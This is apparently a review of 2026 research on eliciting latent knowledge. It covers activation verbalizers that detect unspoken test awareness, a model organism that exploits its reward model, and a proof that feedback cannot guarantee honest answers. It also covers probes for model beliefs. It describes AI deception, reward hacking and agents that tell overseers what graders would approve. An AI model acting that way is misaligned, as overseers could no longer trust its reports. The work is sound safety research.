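The team also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. In one scenario, the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning in that transcript didn't mention a test, but the verbalizer wrote "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions showed awareness of a test in 16% of transcripts from a test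 of destructive coding, 26% of problems from a public coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations.

The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description referred to a test, so these figures don't estimate how often the model believed it was in a test. On the blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed awareness of a test less often than the model's written reasoning did.

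A verbalizer that can recover the prompt from the activations could recognise a benchmark question from its wording, even if the model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check this by rewriting prompts to be more realistic. The descriptions then mentioned a test less often or equally often, but that would also happen if the verbalizer were judging the text. In a more informative check, they left the prompt unchanged and pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. The descriptions mentioned a test more or less often, as expected. This shows that the descriptions respond to the activations, though the model's replies may also have changed.

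They also tested whether a description captures something the model uses. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took the description of one activation and changed "reward" to "penalty". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A feature that affects the output is a better candidate for knowledge, by the signs Christiano and colleagues list, than one the model merely contains. But the behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

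In a separate test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model organism, which exploits flaws it has learned about in the system that scores its answers. With the verbalizer and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of this model, so it had also learned the hidden motive, and Li and colleagues had shown that a reader can present its own knowledge as the target's. The auditor benefits whether the verbalizer draws on the activations or its own knowledge, but the result is weaker evidence that it was reading the activations.

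Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its reply whenever it recognises a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The sign is supposed to show, on every prompt, whether the model recognised a test. They tried ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method related to the logit lens, and activation oracles, but not natural language autoencoders. None of the methods they tried could reliably predict from the earlier activations whether the sign would appear.

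They conclude that these methods aren't yet reliable, even when the model relies on obvious cues. The sign may also be an imperfect label, because when the instructions stated outright that the conversation was a test, the model produced it on nearly all questions from one general-knowledge benchmark but on only 7.5% of those from one safety benchmark.

### What a false description can still convey

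Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's descriptions often contained false claims, and that these didn't become rarer with training. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records included a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims repeated across the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so the error rate for claims about the model's thinking is unknown. Running the verbalizer on every token of a long transcript is also impractical, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

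Still, this is the first of these readers whose training score comes from the activation. If the activation represents a theft, the description "the diamond is safe" gives the reconstructor false information. Training no longer rewards the reader for a mistake just because a person would make it, although the summaries used at the start may leave the reader with some tendency to make such mistakes.

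Entrants to the 2022 contest had suggested nearly the same test, but others objected that the reporter's answers could contain a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the verbalizer's choice of words probably doesn't carry much hidden information.

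Translating a description would not remove a code carried by the choice of facts. The false claims show some sign of such a code. Deleting a false claim related to the passage harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim, though less than deleting a true one, and the differences were noisy. For instance, naming the wrong chronicle still indicates to the reconstructor that the passage is about Korean court history. A false statement can therefore improve the score even without a deliberate code.

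Omission may be the bigger risk for the vault. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's layers up to the one the activation comes from, so given a description of the scene, it can probably work out some of what the target would have computed. Training rewards the verbalizer for mentioning the theft only if that improves the reconstruction more than other details would. Whether the diamond is there might change only a small part of the activation, even though it matters a great deal to the owner. At a score of 0.8, the reconstruction still misses a fifth of the variation, which could include this fact.

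An oracle could be asked about the diamond directly, but it may guess its answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizers further to answer questions, and found that simple rewording could shift the scores by about ten percentage points. They therefore trust unprompted descriptions more. If a verbalizer mentions Russian when nobody has asked about languages, it can't have guessed that from a question.

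### Can a model report on itself?

These readers start as copies of the model they read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this helps because models already have some ability to put their own activations into words. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the evidence for such an ability is weaker than it seems. They say that for a model to introspect, its report must depend on its internal states in a way the input alone can't explain, and the model must represent something *about* those states, not just use them.

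In an earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. After seeing some labelled sentences, the model predicted the groups of new ones, apparently by using its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the representations of the words before the model's layers had processed them. These classifiers did at least as well as the model, so the input was enough to predict the groups. When the team instead grouped the sentences by a direction in the activations that had no connection with meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group.

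In an earlier experiment, researchers added a concept's direction to a Claude model's activations, and the model sometimes noticed. Singh and colleagues repeated this with four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. In this condition too, the models often reported that someone had altered their activations, even when told to distinguish the two cases. They seem to have detected that something was unusual, but not what caused it. The Claude model wasn't available outside Anthropic, so the original result may have a different explanation.

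Only the condition about internal states is essential for ELK. The owner wants to know where the diamond is, and a reporter can use the predictor's information to answer without representing anything about its own thinking. The critique doesn't show that trained readers fail, since they receive the activations directly, but it removes one reason to expect that a copy of a model will start out as an honest reader of that model. A test can show that a reader is honest only if it includes cases where the text suggests one answer and the activations contain another, as with the shuffled biographies.

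## A proof that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty (June 2026)

Developers can run such a test only on questions whose answers they already know. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues asked whether correct feedback on those questions could guarantee honest answers to the others, and proved that it can't for a broad class of training methods. Anyone who accepted the 2021 argument would have expected this result. The proof is useful because it states the assumptions behind that argument, and so shows which methods the argument might not apply to.

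The paper's main example is code review. An agent reads code snippets and reports whether each one is correct, and an engineer grades the reports. During training, the engineer judges every snippet correctly. Afterwards, the agent also receives snippets with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

### A diagram with a decision in it

Friedl and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes. It has no fixed probabilities, and the arrows into it come from what the agent can see when it chooses. A utility node gives the agent's reward. The arrows between the other nodes now stand for causes, so the diagram also shows what would happen if someone changed part of the world.

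In the code-review diagram, $Y$ is whether a snippet is correct, $D$ is the agent's answer, and $E$ is the engineer's verdict, a best guess from what they can see. The reward is 1 if $D$ matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. A variable is observable if the developers can find out its value, and latent if they can't. The developers can compute a reward only from observable variables. They would like to reward the agent for matching $Y$, or for matching its own beliefs, but when both are latent they have to use $E$ instead.

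The theorems use three more definitions.

- An agent is a rule that supplies a policy (a way of choosing answers) for every set of circumstances. Circumstances change when the probabilities at some node change, for instance because programmers start to write more complicated code.
- An agent is robustly capable on a set of circumstances if its policy earns the highest possible average reward in each of them.
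- A training strategy consists of a reward, a procedure for collecting data in the circumstances the developers can create, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent.

A training strategy solves ELK if it produces a robustly capable agent that answers honestly, even about latent variables.

### When honest answers are true

There are two diagrams to keep apart. One describes the real environment, and the other, $M^A$, describes what the agent believes about it. A truthful answer gives the real value of $Y$. An answer $y$ is honest if, given the agent's observations $o$,

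$$\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=\hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat y.$$

So the honest answer is the agent's best guess, however unsure the agent is. An agent that considers a snippet 60% likely to be correct is honest if it answers "correct". Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because language models usually make plain assertions instead of stating probabilities. But an honest answer under this definition can leave out the agent's uncertainty, which the owner of a vault would probably want to know about.

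The paper illustrates the difference between honesty and truth with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether players are offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, so a referee who repeats their calls is honest but occasionally wrong because he lacks information. Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he believes they have been bribed and overrules a correct call. He is also honest and has all the information he needs, but his model of the world is bad.

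Theorem 4.1 states that honest and truthful answers coincide when an agent's observations settle the value of $Y$ and the agent is capable enough. The theorem builds on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent must have a nearly accurate causal model if it does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes.

Let $\delta$ be the most reward the agent loses under any of those changes, compared with the best policy. When $\delta$ is small, the agent's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $C\delta$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the environment. The observations determine $Y$, so the real probability of the right answer is 1, and the agent's is at least $1 - C\delta$. For example, if $C$ were 5 and $\delta$ were 0.05, the agent's probability would be at least 0.75. The right answer is the agent's best guess whenever the agent gives it a probability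 above one half.

This seems to make honesty easy to train, since developers could reward true answers. The reward would work even for an agent that is sometimes wrong. If the agent thinks a snippet is 70% likely to be faulty, it expects to earn 0.7 by reporting a fault and 0.3 by reporting none.

Economists and statisticians have long used rewards of this kind. A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster according to what happens, and the expected payment is highest when the forecaster states their real probabilities. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so people do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain that neither method solves ELK, because a scoring rule requires knowing the outcome and an auction requires handing over the object. ELK requires training that leaves an agent honest after the rewards stop, on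 questions whose answers nobody will learn.

### Two goals with the same reward

The table uses invented numbers to compare two agents on the code-review task. The engineer grades 1,000 training snippets without a mistake. Of 100 later snippets, 20 have faults that the engineer can't see, and both agents understand the code well enough to find them.

| | Reports whether the code is correct | Reports what the engineer would conclude |
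|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True answers on the later snippets | 100 | 80 |
| Later answers the engineer would approve | 80 | 100 |

A developer who kept collecting the engineer's grades after training would prefer the wrong agent. Asking the agent about itself doesn't help either. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a questioner asks such a model if it is now completely honest, and it says yes because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

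Friedl and colleagues call the agent on the right an evaluation simulator. The term is broader than "human simulator" because the evaluator could also be another AI or a set of automated tests. The simulator's failure is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances (here, the ability to read code) but uses them for a goal other than the intended one.

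Lemma 1 covers any two goals of this kind, whether or not they involve honesty. Suppose the same policies are best for both goals in all the training circumstances, but in some other circumstances every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere also does perfectly by the first goal in training, so a strategy that might produce any robustly capable agent might produce this one. In the other circumstances, the agent does very badly by the first goal, which is the one the developers intended.

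Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to ELK. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but some elsewhere, "give the most probable answer" and "match the evaluator" are two such goals. A strategy that is indifferent between the robustly capable agents may therefore produce the simulator instead of an honest agent.

### If the engineer makes mistakes in training

Theorem 5.1 has a stronger conclusion. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

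Suppose the engineer usually overlooks timing errors. The agent reads a snippet that it considers 95% likely to have one, but it expects only a 10% chance that the engineer will mark the snippet as faulty. Reporting the fault then earns 0.1 on average, and reporting that the code is correct earns 0.9. The best policy is to report that the code is correct, so any agent without that policy isn't robustly capable. There are no longer two equally good agents that training could produce.

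Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer judges the code perfectly but presses the wrong key one time in ten, the chance of a "faulty" verdict is

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86,$$

and honesty still pays. A mistake counts as learnable only if the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. By this definition, even a predictable weakness can be harmless. If the engineer caught 70% of timing errors, never flagged correct code, and gave the agent no clue as to which errors would slip through, reporting the fault would still earn about 0.67.

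The proof also has to show that the agent doesn't believe its own answer, which it does using the result that capable agents have accurate beliefs. That result requires near-optimal behaviour under a wide range of changes, which may be much wider than the range in training. An agent that had mastered only the training cases might miss the same things as the engineer, and would then give the wrong answer honestly.

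The theorem also describes these agents as evaluation simulators, which is a little stronger than the proof supports. The proof shows that they match the engineer's verdicts in training, including the wrong ones. An agent that hid the timing errors but honestly reported every kind of fault that never came up in training would earn the same reward. The theorem doesn't address whether gradient descent would ever find such an agent. Real training stops short of the best possible policy, so student models trained on a weak teacher's labels can correct some of the teacher's mistakes without contradicting the theorem.

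### What the theorems leave open

The "may" in Theorem 5.2 applies whether the simulator appears in half of all training runs or one in a billion. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. Once this indifference is assumed, most of the remaining proof consists of showing that the simulator is one of the robustly capable agents, which the informal argument had already made plausible.

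The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, ruling out a guarantee of honesty from any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But such a strategy need not be indifferent, because gradient descent finds some solutions more readily than others. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions earlier in training. They suggest that if a model has a strong concept of what its trainers want, the intended behaviour may be the simplest fit to its feedback, even if the feedback contains some errors. A preference for simpler functions would also favour the simulator if predicting the engineer were simpler than reporting the truth.

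Because the definition includes the phrase "for all the developers know", a strategy with a helpful bias that nobody knows about still counts as indifferent, even if every agent it produces is honest. That is reasonable for a theorem about guarantees, but it means the theorem can't be used to predict what ordinary training will do.

Methods that use activations can escape the theorem in a similar way. Its definitions treat an agent only as a rule for choosing answers, with no internal calculation to inspect. A penalty on how a reporter computes its answers could give developers a reason to expect the honest agent, so the strategy would no longer be indifferent. The counterexamples from 2021 and 2022 still count against such penalties, but the theorem doesn't. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

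Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. The proof therefore leaves out what the Alignment Research Center, which originated the problem, had described as its core difficulty: learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This assumption strengthens the negative result, because the guarantee fails even when everybody has the same concepts, but it makes the reassuring Theorem 4.1 less useful. Friedl and colleagues point out that without shared variables it is hard even to define an honest answer, since the question may be about something that doesn't exist in the agent's model.

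Other assumptions are more technical. The questions are only about the values of variables, not about what causes what. The evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, an assumption the authors call overly optimistic. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also require that the agent's answer affects its reward only directly, not through anything else. This holds when a grader only marks answers, but not when an owner acts on them and then rewards the AI for the result. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need this condition, because its proof only requires that a suitable simulator exists.

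Unlike the argument of Christiano and colleagues, the proof does not require an account of how a particular predictor works internally. It also gives exact conditions for the two failures that they described with examples. It does not address whether the honest reporter or the simulator is easier to learn, a question that took up much of their report, and its theorems hold either way.

### Changing what training rewards

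Two papers from the following two months propose ways around the same problem, although neither cites the theorems. Harris and colleagues describe a better grader after training, which changes whom the agent simulates but doesn't prevent simulation. An agent that reproduced a perfect reviewer's verdicts would be truthful.

Harris and colleagues recognise that a model might not take the new description at face value. No perfect reviewer ever graded the model, so it could use the description to guess which real reviewer is grading, and answer to suit that reviewer. They expect the description to have some effect but are uncertain how much. Lemma 1 could also apply to this pair of goals, because satisfying the described reviewer and satisfying the likely real one can earn the same reward throughout training.

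Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor without rewarding approval. (Ward worked on both this paper and the proof.) The predictor estimates how probable statements are, and its training data separates what somebody claimed from what is true. A code review would enter the data as "the engineer wrote that this snippet is correct". The statement "this snippet is correct" would be a hidden variable that might explain why the engineer wrote that. Developers could then ask about the engineer's claim, which should get the simulator's answer, or about the code itself, which should get the honest one.

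This avoids the conditions of Theorem 5.1, because training doesn't reward the predictor for agreeing with the engineer about the code. But the hidden statement is still ambiguous. Nobody observes it in the difficult cases, so its meaning to the predictor depends on what it helps explain, and "the engineer would believe that this snippet is correct" explains the review at least as well as "this snippet is correct" does.

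Bengio and colleagues expect the network to adopt the factual meaning because one fact can explain evidence from many sources, including measurements and the results of running programs. This argument is good for code, because a fault that the engineer overlooks can still crash the program, and the engineer's opinion doesn't explain the crash. The argument is weaker for a vault where all the evidence comes from cameras that the same plan has corrupted. They treat this expectation as an assumption that needs testing, and acknowledge that "ELK is not fully resolved", partly because a network might hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

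Bengio and colleagues also argue that a predictor could do serious damage only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that such predictors are extremely rare. In their illustration, a predictor that checks a chatbot's replies would have to make 100 wrong judgments for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in $10^{20000}$ would make them all. Their safety theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration does, and the simulator shows how misleading that could be. It follows the single rule "report what a reviewer would conclude", so it makes all 10,000 mistakes if a reviewer would be fooled each time. They could answer that their training penalises any departure from the honest probabilities, including this one, but that holds only if the hidden statements have come to mean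 what people intend by them.

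## Whether a model has a belief to report (2023 to 2026)

The formal definition of an honest answer is the agent's own best guess, so it applies only to an agent that has one. A language model, as Farquhar and colleagues pointed out, benefits from representing what many different people believe, and it could do that without a separate representation that serves as its own view. This is easy to overlook in the SmartVault example because the predictor's only job is to forecast the footage, and it seems natural to suppose that it has a single view of where the diamond is.

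*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which a model learns a range of characters, or personas, by learning to predict text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the familiar helpful assistant. If this is right, "what the model believes" could mean what the assistant character believes, or something that stays the same whichever character the model plays.

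Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for the second kind of belief. They had models play historical characters and used truth probes to score false claims that the character would have accepted. Darwin, for example, would have agreed that light travels through an invisible aether. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

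| Training | Rise in probe score | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from training a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Sturgeon and colleagues tested it on other falsehoods, and the probe score for emergent misalignment was measured on claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

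Telling the model to be Darwin made it claim his identity every time but barely changed how the probes separated true from false. So the model's internal distinction between true and false seems to persist under light role-play. Deeper training changes it, but by much less than the model's behaviour would suggest.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probes may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is, and their results give some reason to worry. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after the lightest training, which implies a score of about 0.38 before that training, well above the average for falsehoods. Perhaps these statements just differ from the ones used to train the probes. But a probe that partly detects whether people have believed a statement would produce the same result, and it would be no use for detecting a hidden theft.

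### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal feature counts as a belief. A feature can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the feature is mostly right about things the model ought to know. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well, so a feature that is usually wrong explains nothing.
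- Coherence: it obeys logic and probability, and it doesn't change when someone rewords the claim. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way for cities, numbers and job applicants. Otherwise they can't use it on subjects where they don't already know the answers.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write. Suppose a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends a newspaper, the feature was doing some work.

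No single standard is enough. Probes chosen only for accuracy failed on sentences containing "not", and a search based only on coherence can find what most people believe rather than what the model believes.

The truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 shows how a feature can meet some standards and miss others. It was accurate on their statements, and it met the standard of use to some extent, since changing it changed whether the model called a statement true. But the direction seemed to differ between closely related groups of sentences, such as plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, and partly against coherence too. By contrast, the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues described works across many subjects, but the model may not use it.

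Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a belief also has to be stable over time. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can end up represented as non-factual, and the reverse. This happens to claims the conversation is about, while general knowledge mostly stays the same. Steering the model along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. So a feature that looks accurate when researchers fit a probe can mean something else later in the conversation.

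These standards might not exclude a human simulator in a language model. The feature "what a careful person would conclude" is right on settled questions, which are the only ones where researchers can check accuracy. It is as coherent as careful people are, and it can be uniform because people have opinions on every subject. It probably also passes the test of use, because the model learned to predict what people write. The standards work better for a vault predictor, which forecasts what the camera records. Changing the predictor's representation of where the diamond is should sometimes change the forecast, but changing its representation of what a viewer would conclude shouldn't. This test is close to the signs of knowledge in ARC's 2021 report, which require a feature to improve the model's performance on its original task.

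### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, set the more ambitious goal of identifying a system's propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a claim, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or giving it a probability of one in four. Chalmers argues that finding the concepts active in a network isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in "don't kill humans". Finding the whole claim isn't enough either, since a system that expects a war is very different from one that wants a war.

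He therefore proposes thought logging, in which a second system reads the first one's calculations and lists the first one's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 wins, the goal of making that move, and then the move. The idea goes back to a puzzle that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was how to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all of them for a neural network.

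There is no accepted theory for getting from facts about a model to its beliefs. Most existing theories rely on two principles, often combined. Under the information principle, an internal state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Under the use principle, it represents whatever it steers later processing and behaviour towards.

The difference matters for the vault. Suppose some state of the predictor is active whenever a viewer would conclude that the diamond is there. In all the ordinary scenes, it is also active when the diamond is there and inactive when it isn't. A theory based only on correlations during training could then count the state as the predictor's belief that the diamond is there, and count its activity during a hidden theft as a mistaken belief. Only the state's effects on the rest of the calculation could show that this interpretation is wrong.

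Chalmers finds that current methods each give part of a log. Probes rely on information, and someone has to know the truth to train them. Other researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But the model still didn't complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, so the edit hadn't changed anything as robust as a belief. Another team trained separate probes for names and countries, plus one that detects which name goes with which country, and could read off facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". Of his examples, this is the closest to a log, but it works only in small artificial worlds. He expects the project to take decades.

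### Does it matter if "belief" is the wrong word?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, objected to describing language models with words like "knows" and "believes", because such words encourage people to see the models as more human than they are. On his account, a bare language model only predicts which words come next.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people track the truth about at least some things because that helps them do so. A model could likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. They accept that a model may not track the truth, in which case they think talk of its beliefs wouldn't be very useful.

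Chalmers suggests avoiding the argument over whether a system has a mind by using a broader notion of attitude. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. In a seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls a language model's attitudes in this broader sense quasi-beliefs, and argues that they belong to the thread of a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

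The doubt about whether models have minds matters little for ELK, because a representation as simple as the thermostat's would be enough. The possibility that a model has many views rather than one is more serious. A model might use one representation of the diamond to forecast footage, another to predict what the guard will write, and a third to answer questions. If these disagree, it is unclear which answer would be honest.

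Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about what beliefs are, with some identifying them with internal representations and others with patterns of behaviour. The behavioural view has a practical advantage, because researchers can test a model for beliefs in this sense without access to its internals.

### When actions reveal more than the stated probability

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares what models say with what they do. The researchers describe a patient to a model and ask how probable a disease is. In a separate conversation, they give the model the same description and ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. They know whether the patient has the disease.

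Let $p$ be the stated probability, $a$ the action and $\theta$ the truth. If $p$ sums up everything the model takes into account about the disease, then

$$a \perp \theta \mid p,$$

which means that once we know $p$, learning $a$ doesn't help us predict $\theta$. If it does help, the model's actions depend on something that its stated probability leaves out.

In an invented example, a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% probability of having a disease. Sixty of them have it, so the figure is perfectly calibrated. The model also diagnoses the disease in 80 of the patients and rules it out in the other 120. If the condition held, about 30% of each group would be ill, but here 40 of the 80 are ill and 20 of the 120. Predicting 0.3 for everyone gives an average squared error of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Predicting $1/2$ for the first group and $1/6$ for the second gives about 0.183, 13% lower.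 The model can distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, although it gave them all the same probability.

Yamin and colleagues measured this reduction on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1 |
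| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5 |

Two of the intervals include zero, but a more direct statistical test found some leftover information in all 16 combinations of model and task. The averages also obscure large differences between tasks. DeepSeek-R1's actions reduced the error by 22% on heart disease, but on the other tasks they either barely reduced it or increased it.

Noise could explain the leftover information even if the model is withholding nothing. The model gives its two answers in separate conversations, and if each is a noisy summary of the same evidence, the two together will predict better than either one alone.

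A model that chose its probabilities and actions at random would satisfy the condition, because neither would depend on the patient. So Yamin and colleagues also tested a second condition, that a higher stated probability moves a model towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. They found clear evidence of this in nine of the 16 combinations, and a clear violation only for Llama on the fever task. They prove that a model that meets both conditions behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent that believes what it says. They caution that passing is closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it, and that a sophisticated enough agent could misreport and still pass.

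### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Seven months later, Smolin and Wilder (2026) dropped the assumption that any single answer is the model's belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they treated belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly, and tested whether one such number could predict what a model would say next.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For each case they asked 16 questions, of which three were about probability and 13 called for a yes-or-no decision. If $z$ is the hidden belief, the chance that the model says yes to decision $j$ is given by

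$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

For example, with $\alpha_j = 1.39$ and $\beta_j = 2$, a belief of 0.2 gives a 20% chance of yes, a belief of one third gives 50%, and a belief of 0.5 gives 80%. Under the formula, the chance must rise with the belief. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any behaviour, so a good fit would not be evidence of anything.

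For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one group of answers correctly ranked pairs of cases in the other group about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A formula fitted on two areas still worked well on the third. Results were much worse for weaker models, whose answers also shifted with the wording. They often needed a higher probability before saying yes if the question was about accepting a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

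Collecting all 16 answers is usually unnecessary. Smolin and Wilder measured how far above chance they could predict the other answers from the stated probability alone, as a share of how far above chance they could predict them from everything else the model said. If chance were 50% and the two figures were 87% and 90%, the share would be $37/40$, or about 93%. For the best models, the share was over 90%. On questions like these, asking a strong model for a probability is a good way to find out what its other answers depend on.

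This is relevant to the worry that a model has many views and none of its own. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions, as one would expect if the answers came from a single view. But the experiment put every question to the same assistant in much the same role, so it couldn't show whether the model would hold that view in another role.

A model's view also depends on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability more than once after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. This fits Chalmers's suggestion that quasi-beliefs belong to conversations. Anyone who asks such a model for its belief has to specify whether they mean its belief before or after it has reasoned about the question.

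### A human simulator takes the tests

A camera might show a diamond in 100 forecasts, although a robber has taken the diamond in 20 of them. A human simulator would report in all 100 cases that the diamond is almost certainly safe. It would also answer yes every time someone asked whether to approve the plan or accept a bet that the diamond is there.

The simulator meets Yamin and colleagues' standard. Its choices are the same in all 100 cases, so they add no information beyond its stated probability. It is wrong about 20 diamonds, but their method doesn't penalise a false belief that an agent sincerely acts on. Smolin and Wilder's formula would also fit the simulator very well. The formula's hidden number would be how sure a viewer would be, and that number would predict all of the simulator's answers.

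Another reporter might also call every diamond safe but turn down the bet in 15 of the 20 thefts. Both methods could catch this one, because its choices depend on something that its reports omit. Yamin and colleagues' method would require knowing which diamonds had been stolen, which the vault's owner doesn't know. Smolin and Wilder's method would require only the reporter's answers, since it would find decisions that the stated probabilities can't predict, so it is more useful to an owner who suspects a model of saying one thing and acting on another.

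Both methods are limited because the actions they use, diagnosing an imaginary patient and accepting an imaginary bet, are still answers to questions. In the vault example, these answers would come from the reporter, but the knowledge the owner wants is in the predictor, where it affects the forecast of the footage. A reporter can give perfectly consistent answers without ever using that knowledge.
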